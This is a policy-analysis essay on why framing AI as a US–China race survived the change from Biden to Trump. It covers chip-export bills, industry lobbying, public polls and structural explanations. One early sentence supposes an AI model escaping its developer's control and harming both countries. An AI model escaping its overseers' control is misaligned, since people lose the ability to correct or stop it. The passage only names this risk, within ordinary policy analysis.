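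The AI channel is still far less developed than the Cold War arrangements became. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. That gave officials a fairly clear test for when to send a message. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control mostly concerned threats between states, while AI risk also comes from criminals, terrorists and systems that do not behave as their makers intended. In the United States, competing companies build the technology, so the government may learn of an incident late.

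Because of these differences, the two countries share more dangers than the comparison to a nuclear hotline suggests. A model that escaped its developer's control could harm both countries even if neither government intended it. Bessent's concern about nonstate actors also has a Cold War parallel. In the 1960s, Washington and Moscow cooperated to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, even as they enlarged their own arsenals.

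The 2026 talks look much more like an effort to manage risk within a rivalry than a return to basing policy on a shared threat. Neither government has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become or let the other inspect anything. The United States works more closely with its ally Britain. In July, American and British institutes jointly tested a Chinese model and published the results, while Bessent has offered Beijing only an exchange of methods. Sullivan's advice to "compete like hell" while managing the competition suggests that Biden's talks had the same basic character. The presidents differ more over international rules, which Biden also tried to build and Trump rejects.

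A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

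## Congress, companies and public opinion across the transition

A new president took office in January 2025, but most members of Congress kept their seats and the same companies still led the AI industry. If lasting conditions lead Americans to frame AI as a rivalry with China, Congress and these companies are likely to do so under both presidents, even when the president eases pressure on China.

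### The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party

The House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 in January 2023 to create its select committee on China. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, became its chairman in 2024 and kept the post after Trump returned to office. He then objected to each of Trump's main decisions to let Nvidia sell China better chips.

In July 2025, days after Nvidia said it would regain access to the Chinese market for its H20, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the chip was significantly better than anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). A month later he proposed an alternative, described in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). China could buy chips slightly better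 than the best it could mass-produce, but the United States would aim to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of its own. The plan drew on both theories of how to beat China, since Chinese developers would still have a reason to buy American chips but the cap would stop them from catching up.

When Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, Moolenaar told the Commerce Department that "export controls that President Trump put in place have been highly effective", according to the House Select Committee on China. This gave Trump too much credit, since Biden had issued the main rules on AI chips. It also let Moolenaar oppose the decision by appealing to Trump's own record.

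Other members criticized the H200 decision for different reasons. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quoted Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who said China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if it had free access to Nvidia's chips. Democrats accused Trump of trading away national security for short-term economic gain. Democrats had partisan reasons to attack Trump, so the Republican objections are better evidence that members cared about the rivalry itself.

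### The chip-export bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress first tried to write its own rules through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that it passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Senators voted 77 to 20 for the whole package, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that negotiators later dropped the measure after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

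Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, went further. As Khawam describes the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. Officials would have to refuse licences for anything more powerful, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration produced an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

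Congress's power to block a sale is weak. Mast copied it from a 1976 law on arms exports. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law, but none has stopped a sale, because a president can veto them. Khawam argues that the notices matter more than the votes, since they force a president to defend each sale in public.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, agreed with a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. Around a dozen conservative influencers also attacked the bill within two days. Their posts used very similar wording, and two contained the same typo. Nobody has established who organized the campaign.

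| Bill | What it would do | Main supporters | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Jim Banks (Republican), Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Passed the Senate in 2025; dropped from the final defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China; let Congress review others | Mast in the House; Banks and Warren in the Senate | Passed House committee 42–2; cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
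| Chip Security Act | Track advanced chips after export | Banks, Warren | Passed House committee; cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines | Banks, Warren | Passed House committee; cleared for the defence bill |

The Senate version of OVERWATCH, introduced on 30 April 2026, had two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented it as a continuation of Trump's work, noting that his H200 rule had adopted the central idea of the GAIN AI Act. By July senators planned to add all three later bills to the defence bill, despite significant opposition from the technology industry, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). They had also shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months.

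The administration saw no need for further chip restrictions. Bessent told CNBC in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Two weeks later, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, backed the three chip bills for the first time, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. His was the last approval the bills needed to be added to the defence package, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the package.

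On the day of Scott's endorsement, Huang told Scott's committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) described sharp questions from both parties.

The bills are strong evidence that rivalry with China has support in Congress independent of the president, because Republicans pursued them against the wishes of their own party's president. But members also wanted more control over export policy, a motive that would have existed without China. Congress has not yet shown that it would override a veto.

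### The 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names three American users that briefed the investigators: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They had used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

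The chairmen found that American firms chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best available, and that no open American model matched them at the price. They also concluded that much of China's progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. They attributed the spread of Chinese models to a Chinese strategy of making other countries dependent (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

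Their main comparison was with the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about both in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison works well for cost and habit but less well for removal, because a company can often replace one downloaded model with another far more easily than a carrier can replace its radio masts. Replacement is harder if the company has built its own products around the model.

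The chairmen wanted the government to support American open models, find out where Chinese ones were running, punish the copying of American models and work with allies. They treated Chinese success in the American market as a security problem, even where buyers were satisfied. The report gives the views of two Republican chairmen, not of Congress as a whole, though Democrats such as Khanna had also pressed the administration to publish more about the risks of Chinese models.

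### What companies told each administration

OpenAI's public position changed a great deal, and much of that change came under Biden. In May 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and he and two colleagues proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In July 2024 he wrote in the Washington Post about a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. He wanted more American data centres and still favoured some international body.

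When the White House requested suggestions for the Action Plan, OpenAI's March 2025 submission asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use all available data and American ones could not. It also called DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Each of these proposals would have helped OpenAI, since publishers were suing it over copyright and DeepSeek was offering a cheap substitute for its products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that two months later Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

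Anthropic's submission that month asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20, government testing of powerful models, and better protection of their weights. This matched what Amodei had argued in January, before Trump took office. According to Khawam, he later compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam notes that AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips, while chipmakers profit from selling them. Anthropic's commercial interest therefore matched its argument. But in September 2025 it also stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, at a cost it estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that it did not invoke China only when doing so was profitable.

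Under both presidents, Nvidia cited threats to American leadership as a reason to let it sell more chips. In January 2025 it opposed Biden's diffusion rule, arguing that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and only appeared to be aimed at China. Under Trump, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then softened this to say that China was very close behind the United States.

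Nvidia became more conciliatory as Congress acted. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against the GAIN AI Act and then claiming to support it. That week Nvidia also said it would require some overseas customers to install software that can track its chips for American audits. Nvidia had less to lose from these concessions than it once did because, as Faisal reports, it had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

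Other companies argued that beating China required policies that suited their existing businesses. Google, which rents out computing power, complained in its 2025 submission that Biden's export rules burdened American cloud providers. Meta, which was then giving away the weights of its models, called open models essential to winning. The firms disagreed about chips, state laws and openness, but hardly any of them told Trump's officials that the race was the wrong goal. They had little to gain from doing so, since the White House had asked for advice on how to secure American dominance.

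Advocates of regulation sometimes used the same language. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the GAIN AI Act as a way to "keep the U.S. ahead on AI development", according to Washington Technology.

In 2026 the leading laboratories returned to the idea of common rules. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Altman again suggested that the world might need something like the nuclear agency to coordinate AI. In September he backed Amodei's appeal for slower development. Shared limits could benefit the leading companies by making them harder to overtake, but they would also delay those companies' next products. These proposals are the clearest case of American companies using shared-threat framing after January 2025, and they put the companies at odds with a president who rejected global rules.

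### Surveys on racing China and slowing for safety

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most choose safety when pollsters make them choose between the two. Surveys found this before and after Trump returned to office.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution, TIME reported. The wording favored that choice. The careful option was described as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried mainly about China could easily have picked it.

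A poll by America's New Majority Project, also from before Trump's return, tested the argument about China more directly. Two thirds of respondents preferred policies that limited rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. Support for limits fell when the pollsters mentioned that China might become the world leader, but still only a minority chose rapid development.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The survey also found that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project,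 the think tank Schmidt founded, so pro-safety sponsors cannot be the only reason for such results.

In a Fox News poll that December, which named China in the question, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks to the United States, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The polling firm Change Research made the trade-off more explicit. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that majorities supported stricter rules in 2025, even if those rules made American companies less competitive, and in 2026, even if the country might lose its lead to China.

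Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked Trump voters whether they would rather have safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster, or the fastest possible development to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Those who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split evenly, while 54 percent of his other voters chose safety. Neither group gave majority support to the fastest development, but the result was much closer than in polls where caution seemed to have fewer drawbacks.

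| Survey | Dates and sample | Choice offered | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | Late June 2024; 1,040 Americans | Careful, controlled approach, or being first to extremely powerful AI | Large majority for care | Democrats 75%, Republicans 75% for care |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 23–28 March 2025; 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules even if US companies become less competitive, or not | Majority for rules | Majorities in both parties |
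| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025; US adults | Safety rules even if slower, or speed even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for rules | Democrats 88%, Republicans 79% for rules |
| Fox News, in Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care | Majorities in both; Democrats more cautious |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for rules | More Republicans for rules than against |
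| Politico | Published May 2026; 2024 Trump voters | Safety even if China develops faster, or speed even with fewer safeguards | No majority for speed | MAGA 42% to 42%; other Trump voters 54% for safety |

No pollster in the table asked voters the same question before and after January 2025, so the figures cannot show whether opinion shifted with the presidency. The most similar questions were about exports. In the 2024 poll, 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to adversaries such as China. Two years later, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. The questions differ, but Trump's chip sales do not seem to have turned his voters against controls.

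Survey results are closer to the Action Plan's view when the questions ask only about leadership and not about trade-offs. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. RAND concluded that the public shared the administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win, though it had not asked what people would give up to win.

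Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 77 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 considered American leadership at least somewhat important, which is close to RAND's figure. Only 43 percent called it extremely or very important, and Republicans were more likely to do so (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent). Without a matching survey under Biden, it is impossible to tell whether Democrats cared less about the race because Trump was now running it.

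Support for AI policies in polls depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative came with safeguards. Support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. It was highest when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation at all, which few people want.

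Some survey questions are also leading. ARI (2026) gave Republican voters three options for handling risky AI: a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or neither. Nine percent chose neither. Another question began by suggesting that Trump could "force [the Chinese] to agree to American rules", which presents an international agreement as an American victory. Other questions are ambiguous. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 43 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on competition with China and 5 percent a positive one. Some may have feared that America would lose, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

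Voter demand is therefore unlikely to explain why politicians kept talking about a race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) drew a similar contrast between voters and people in power, based on a poll that a coalition of artists commissioned.

### Dissent in both parties

The appeal to rivalry with China failed most visibly in the dispute over state AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into Trump's budget bill in May 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed a version in the Senate. He said at a hearing that "America has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, said at the same hearing that "we want to win against China", but she opposed the moratorium.

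Cruz's main obstacle was a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who argued that states had to protect children and musicians until Congress passed its own law. She briefly accepted a compromise, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, he could not unite Republicans behind the moratorium, despite support from the White House and most of the industry and an argument about China that almost no senator disputed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

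Polls on whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI can seem to support either side. Politico found that 59 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24 percent preferred the states. Yet only 20 percent of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. Many people evidently want federal rules but don't want states barred from regulating before those rules exist.

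On the left, some members of Congress have rejected the race altogether. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which has not become law. The bill goes further than the dispute between Cruz and Blackburn over what winning required, because it would forbid American companies to build the technology that Trump says will decide the contest. Sanders and Casar's position has more public support than its prospects in Congress suggest, though support again depends on the question asked. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 percent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

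## What persistence can show about structural causes

Rivalry framing outlasted the change of president in January 2025, while much of Biden's other AI policy did not. One explanation is that lasting conditions push any president toward it. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, wrote that "Administrations may change, but the structural pressures underlying the relationship will not." They interviewed 33 former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment and concluded that Biden's framing of competition with China had survived into Trump's second term with some adjustments. The more likely the framing was to persist without structural causes, the less its persistence supports a structural explanation.

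### The argument in steps

The argument goes like this:

1. In January 2025, control of the White House passed from one party to the other.
2. Officials went on presenting AI as a contest with China.
3. A factor that changed cannot be what kept the framing in place.
4. Something that stayed the same must therefore have sustained it.

Inferring a structural cause from the framing's persistence resembles what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement in *A System of Logic* (1843). If several cases share an outcome and have only one other circumstance in common, that circumstance is probably the outcome's cause or its effect. Biden and Trump had different parties, advisers and views on regulation, but they governed under the same Constitution, dealt with the same companies and faced the same rival. The comparison therefore counts against party as the cause, but it cannot show which of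 their many shared circumstances mattered.

The third step also has a gap, because two presidents can use the same framing for different reasons. Biden may have feared that democracy would suffer if China led in AI, while Trump may have wanted an argument against regulation. If so, the framing could have persisted without any single lasting cause.

The best-known structural theory of international politics gives the argument only limited support. Waltz (1996) wrote *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* to warn against using his theory to explain the policies of particular governments. He did write that the theory explains why "states similarly placed behave similarly despite their internal differences", and the United States under two presidents looks like a good example.

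Waltz compared states to firms. Under perfect competition, a firm that ignores the market goes out of business, so an economist can predict what firms will do without knowing who runs them. The few large firms in an oligopoly have more choice, so the economist also needs to know about the firms themselves. Waltz thought great powers were more like oligopolists. He wrote that external pressure explains a state's behaviour only when it outweighs the state's internal disposition, "which seldom happens". A president who misjudges a chip rule may weaken the country, but the country will survive, so presidents have considerable freedom to choose.

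### Five possible constants

The usual structural explanation is the balance of power, the distribution of strength among states. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each has reason to watch whichever rival could hurt it most. If the balance of power sustains rivalry framing, we would expect any president to use that framing, and we would expect it to grow stronger as Chinese AI approaches American AI, even when the resulting policies cost American companies money. China was gaining, so the balance was not strictly constant, but China remained the only country close enough to threaten the American lead.

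Realists, scholars who emphasize power and security, disagree about how much power a state should seek. Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, contrasts offensive realists, who think states must plan for the worst and maximize their power, with defensive realists, who think states should aim for security. Defensive realists think a rapid build-up can frighten a harmless rival into arming and leave both countries less safe. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead in advanced chips is close to the offensive view, but a defensive realist could see that policy as dangerous.

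Security agencies could also sustain the framing, because their permanent staff keep collecting intelligence on China and reviewing licences whoever is president. In *Book Talk*, the political scientist Michaela Mattes (2023) recalls that President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines announced a move away from the United States and toward China. The move largely failed to happen, partly because the American alliance was deeply ingrained in his bureaucracy. If American agencies have a similar effect, they should slow a president who tries to loosen controls on China. Trump's officials took only about a month to turn his decision on the H200 into a regulation, which suggests that the agencies had little power to resist him on chips.

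If Congress is the cause, members of both parties should object when a president eases pressure on China, as they did over chip sales. But this does not explain why so many members see China as a rival. Their reasons could include the balance of power, voters or donors.

If industry interests explain the framing's persistence, companies should mention China when doing so helps their business. The record fits this well, although Nvidia and Anthropic used the rivalry to argue for opposite chip policies. Commercial interest can explain why companies kept invoking the rivalry, but it explains less well why officials who disagreed with particular companies did too.

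Mattes argues that electoral incentives favor continuity because leaders in democracies need broad support, so successive leaders often depend on some of the same voters. Biden and Trump both competed for blue-collar workers, which she thinks helps explain why Biden kept so much of Trump's trade policy. This explanation is weaker for AI, since most voters prefer safety to speed when pollsters make them choose. Politicians may still fear looking weak on China, even if few voters are asking for a race.

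These explanations make different predictions about events that would put the framing under strain:

| Constant | If a president eases pressure on China | If Chinese AI falls far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Pressure returns, because the danger remains | Rivalry framing fades |
| Security agencies | Officials delay or weaken the change | It fades slowly, because offices and rules remain |
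| Congress | Members of both parties object | It lasts while members still benefit from it |
| Industry interests | Companies divide according to what they sell | Companies look for another argument |
| Electoral incentives | Opponents accuse the president of weakness | It lasts while voters distrust China |

Congress's objections to chip sales fit several rows of the table, since members may have been responding to Chinese power or to voters. A collapse in Chinese AI would make it easier to tell these explanations apart, but it has not happened.

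### Trump's first term

Counting Biden and Trump as separate cases exaggerates the evidence for structural causes, because Trump helped create the policy that Biden inherited. Chivvis and Hsia describe how Trump's first administration abandoned the hope that trade would turn China into a "responsible stakeholder" in the existing international order. Its 2017 National Security Strategy called China a "revisionist power" and accused it of seeking to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. Biden's officials thought they had inherited a sharper awareness of China but an underdeveloped strategy, which they set out to make more coherent.

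The Foreign Policy Research Institute found it plausible that Biden's chip controls and investment rules belonged to a containment strategy first formulated under Trump. *Trump's China Policy* (Han 2025), written by a researcher at a Chinese institute and published two weeks before the inauguration, called Trump the "principal architect" of the policies directed against China. If that is right, the policy Trump inherited in 2025 was partly his own, and an explanation based entirely on his beliefs would also predict that he kept it.

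Biden's arrival in 2021 is a better test of structural causes, because he had campaigned against Trump and had his own advisers. In November 2020, RSIS (2020), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that Biden's China policy could differ significantly from Trump's because leaders bring different ideas to office. It cited the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose "new thinking" many credit with the rapid end of the Cold War, which structural theories had not predicted. Biden changed the tone toward allies and democracy, but about 18 months into his term, Mishra's *From Trump to Biden, Continuity and Change in the US's China Policy* found that domestic factors, poor relations with Beijing and world events were compelling him to continue much of Trump's policy.

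The 2021 transition therefore supports a structural explanation more strongly than the 2025 transition does. But the rivalry then mainly concerned trade, telecommunications and military competition, and AI was a much smaller political issue. The 2021 transition is good evidence that Biden accepted China as the main rival, and weaker evidence about why officials came to describe AI as a race.

The policy's origins also pose a problem for the structural argument, because American policy changed sharply when Trump first took office, although Chinese power had been growing for decades. This suggests that Trump's choices mattered. Byman and Pollack argued in 2001 that individual leaders matter in general, against political scientists who thought international pressures and domestic institutions left them little influence. Defenders of a structural explanation can reply that the pressure had been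 building. Chivvis and Hsia trace early thinking about a new relationship with China to Barack Obama's later years in office, so Trump may have brought forward a change that another president would have made more slowly.

### DeepSeek's release

The argument also assumes that little apart from the presidency changed in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and the model's strong results convinced many Americans that China was closer behind than they had thought. A week later Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The release is a confounding event because it coincided with the change of president and could have made Trump want to race China even if he had arrived with little interest in doing so.

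The Takshashila Institution thought DeepSeek's launch had increased Washington's attention to semiconductors. The launch also gave companies and members of Congress a vivid example to cite while the White House was preparing its Action Plan. Some of the plan's race language may therefore have been a response to DeepSeek rather than a holdover from the Biden administration.

The order of events shows that DeepSeek's R1 model did not start the rivalry framing under either president. Biden's data centre order, with its talk of racing competitors, came six days before R1's release. Trump talked about competition with China when he announced Stargate, before investors reacted to R1. Several forecasts of continuity were older still. Mattes predicted in September 2023 that there would be "quite a bit of continuity on China" whoever won the next election, because China would remain the main challenger.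 The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected either candidate to keep using chip controls.

These forecasts concerned China policy or export controls, so they do not show how prominent race language would have become without DeepSeek. But the forecasters had reasons to expect continuity without knowing about R1. DeepSeek is best treated as having strengthened the framing when a new administration might have weakened it.

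It is also unclear whether DeepSeek is an alternative to the structural explanation. A Chinese company releasing a strong model is a single event, but it also shows how close China is to the United States in AI, and someone who thinks the balance of power drives policy would expect such news to increase rivalry. But if officials would have used any notable event to justify racing, the important cause is the beliefs they interpreted it through.

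### Shared ideas and the cost of reversal

Political scientists have long argued that shared beliefs in Washington constrain presidents. The Belfer Center's *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, a 2018 brief by Patrick Porter, argues that the United States pursues global primacy largely out of habit. Experts who move between government, universities and think tanks treat American dominance as obviously desirable and dismiss alternatives as naive or isolationist. Even presidents who want change need experienced staff, so they appoint many people who oppose it.

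Porter's examples are Bill Clinton's presidency and the first 18 months of Trump's. Clinton took office soon after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the United States' main military rival, when many people wanted to spend less abroad. His administration kept far more military power than it needed for deterrence, and enlarged NATO after what Porter calls a perfunctory debate. If American strategy simply followed the balance of power, such a large change in the balance should have changed strategy more.

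Porter also observes that officials tend to interpret disasters as reasons to seek more dominance. The response to DeepSeek's R1 fit this pattern, as most officials concluded that the United States had to race harder. They could instead have taken R1 as a sign that chip controls had failed, or that a lasting lead was unrealistic. Layne, another critic of the foreign policy establishment, argues that it exercises "discourse dominance", meaning that it decides which positions other people regard as legitimate. Layne thinks this makes the United States unlikely to accommodate China's rise peacefully.

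This explanation is hard to classify. Expert institutions last longer than presidents, so in one sense they are structural. But the beliefs they pass on could be wrong about the balance of power, and could outlast the conditions that produced them. Jervis describes a similar argument made by constructivists, scholars who think that shared ideas create much of international politics. They say that leaders treat the world as a struggle for power because their teachers told them it was one, and that acting on this belief helps make it true.

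Shared staff are a less convincing explanation for the framing's persistence in 2025. Trump replaced Biden's senior officials, and the most obvious personnel link was to his own first term, when his science adviser, Kratsios, was the country's chief technology officer. Sacks, who came from the technology industry, rejected the theory behind Biden's chip controls but still wanted to win the AI race. The framing survived among people who had neither served together nor agreed on policy, which suggests it had spread well beyond a small group of officials.

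A policy can also last because it is hard to undo. Once the government restricts exports of a chip, companies redesign their products, allies adjust their laws and China prepares its response. Lifting the restriction would give up bargaining power and expose the president to blame if China later used the chips against the United States. Even a president who would never have introduced the restriction would therefore be slower to lift it.

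The difficulty of reversing policy may explain some of the continuity in export controls, but it cannot explain the race language in Trump's AI Action Plan. Trump could have stopped talking about a race without repealing anything or negotiating with an ally, and his first-day revocations had already shown that he was willing to undo Biden's work.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much persistence should change someone's mind. Evidence supports one explanation over another to the extent that the evidence would be more likely if the first were true. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

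Suppose someone begins with even odds between a structural explanation and a leader-driven one, in which the framing depends on the president's own beliefs and aims. Suppose also that the framing would have a 0.9 chance of surviving a change of party if its causes were structural. The result then depends on how likely it was to survive if the causes were leader-driven. If that chance was only 0.2, the probability that the causes are structural becomes:

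(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the chance was 0.7, the calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.56

Persistence moves an undecided person most of the way toward a structural explanation in the 0.2 case, but hardly at all in the 0.7 case. If the framing were equally likely to survive under either explanation, its survival would not change the odds.

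Trump's return to office also affects this calculation. If 2021 and 2025 were treated as independent tests, with 0.2 used for both, each would multiply the odds by 4.5, and the probability would reach about 0.95. If the second test used 0.7 because Trump was returning to his own policy, the probability would be about 0.85, with almost all of the increase coming from the 2021 transition.

Research on leadership changes gives some guidance about which number is more reasonable. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) examines alliances, economic sanctions, trade and United Nations voting in countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. New leaders were more likely to change foreign policy when they depended on different groups of supporters from their predecessors. Democracies were at least as consistent as other countries in every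 area, and often more so, but on trade they too tended to change course when a leader's supporters changed.

If foreign policy in democracies is usually stable, persistence in a single case is unremarkable. But the figure in the example should be the probability that the framing would have survived without structural causes. That general stability does not justify 0.7, because Leeds and Mattes attribute much of it to legislatures and other standing institutions, which are structural causes.

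Polarization is a reason to expect less continuity. Mattes worried that hostility between the parties could lead presidents to undo their predecessors' work simply because the other side had done it. Before the 2024 election, Rachel Myrick of Duke University asked 4,000 Americans to imagine how Harris or Trump would respond to an international crisis, as she reports in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026). People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. In those conditions a new president has more to gain from breaking with the last one's policies, so continuity is more surprising.

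For January 2025, Trump's role in creating the policy and the shock of DeepSeek probably outweigh polarization, which would put the figure closer to 0.7 than to 0.2. This estimate is a judgement. The example also treats the two explanations as alternatives, but both are probably partly true, since lasting pressures can make rivalry likely while the president decides how to respond.

### What survived the change of party and what did not

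Comparing rivalry framing with other parts of Biden's policy gives a sharper test, because they all went through the same transition in the same political system. Rivalry language survived, while Trump removed Biden's language on equity and much of the language on safety. Any explanation of why rivalry language survived has to account for this difference.

Climate policy shows the contrast over a longer period. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left it under Trump, rejoined under Biden and began to leave again on the first day of Trump's second term. Both parties continued to treat China as the main rival through the 2021 and 2025 transitions. Climate policy also had the support of agencies, expert communities and companies with money at stake, so such support is not enough to protect a policy from a hostile president.

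This result counts against explanations based on general inertia. If American institutions resisted all change equally, more of Biden's equity and climate policies should have survived. The result also counts against the idea that Trump reversed whatever Biden had done. The explanation must involve something particular to rivalry with China.

The balance of power is one possible structural cause. It would lead a president to protect policies that seem to make the country stronger and to feel free to drop others. What happened to safety policy fits this fairly well, since the parts that survived were mostly those tied to national security.

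Political coalitions could also explain why the China-rivalry framing persisted. Myrick observes that partisan conflict has spread to tariffs, immigration and climate security, while both parties still support investing in technology to compete with other great powers. Under Leeds and Mattes's theory, a policy should survive a change of president if the old and new presidents' supporters agree on it, and change if they disagree. Few Republican voters wanted Biden's equity rules, but many agreed with Democrats about China.

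These two explanations lead to different predictions when a policy would help the country compete with China but offends the new president's supporters. Subsidies for electric vehicles are one example. A December 2024 Japan Times article described Biden's clean-energy law as part of the economic confrontation with Beijing, and said Trump had promised to end tax credits worth up to $7,500 for each electric vehicle. In July 2025 he signed a law that ended them, although China dominates the production of electric cars and batteries. Skilled immigration, which the Action Plan left out, is a similar case.

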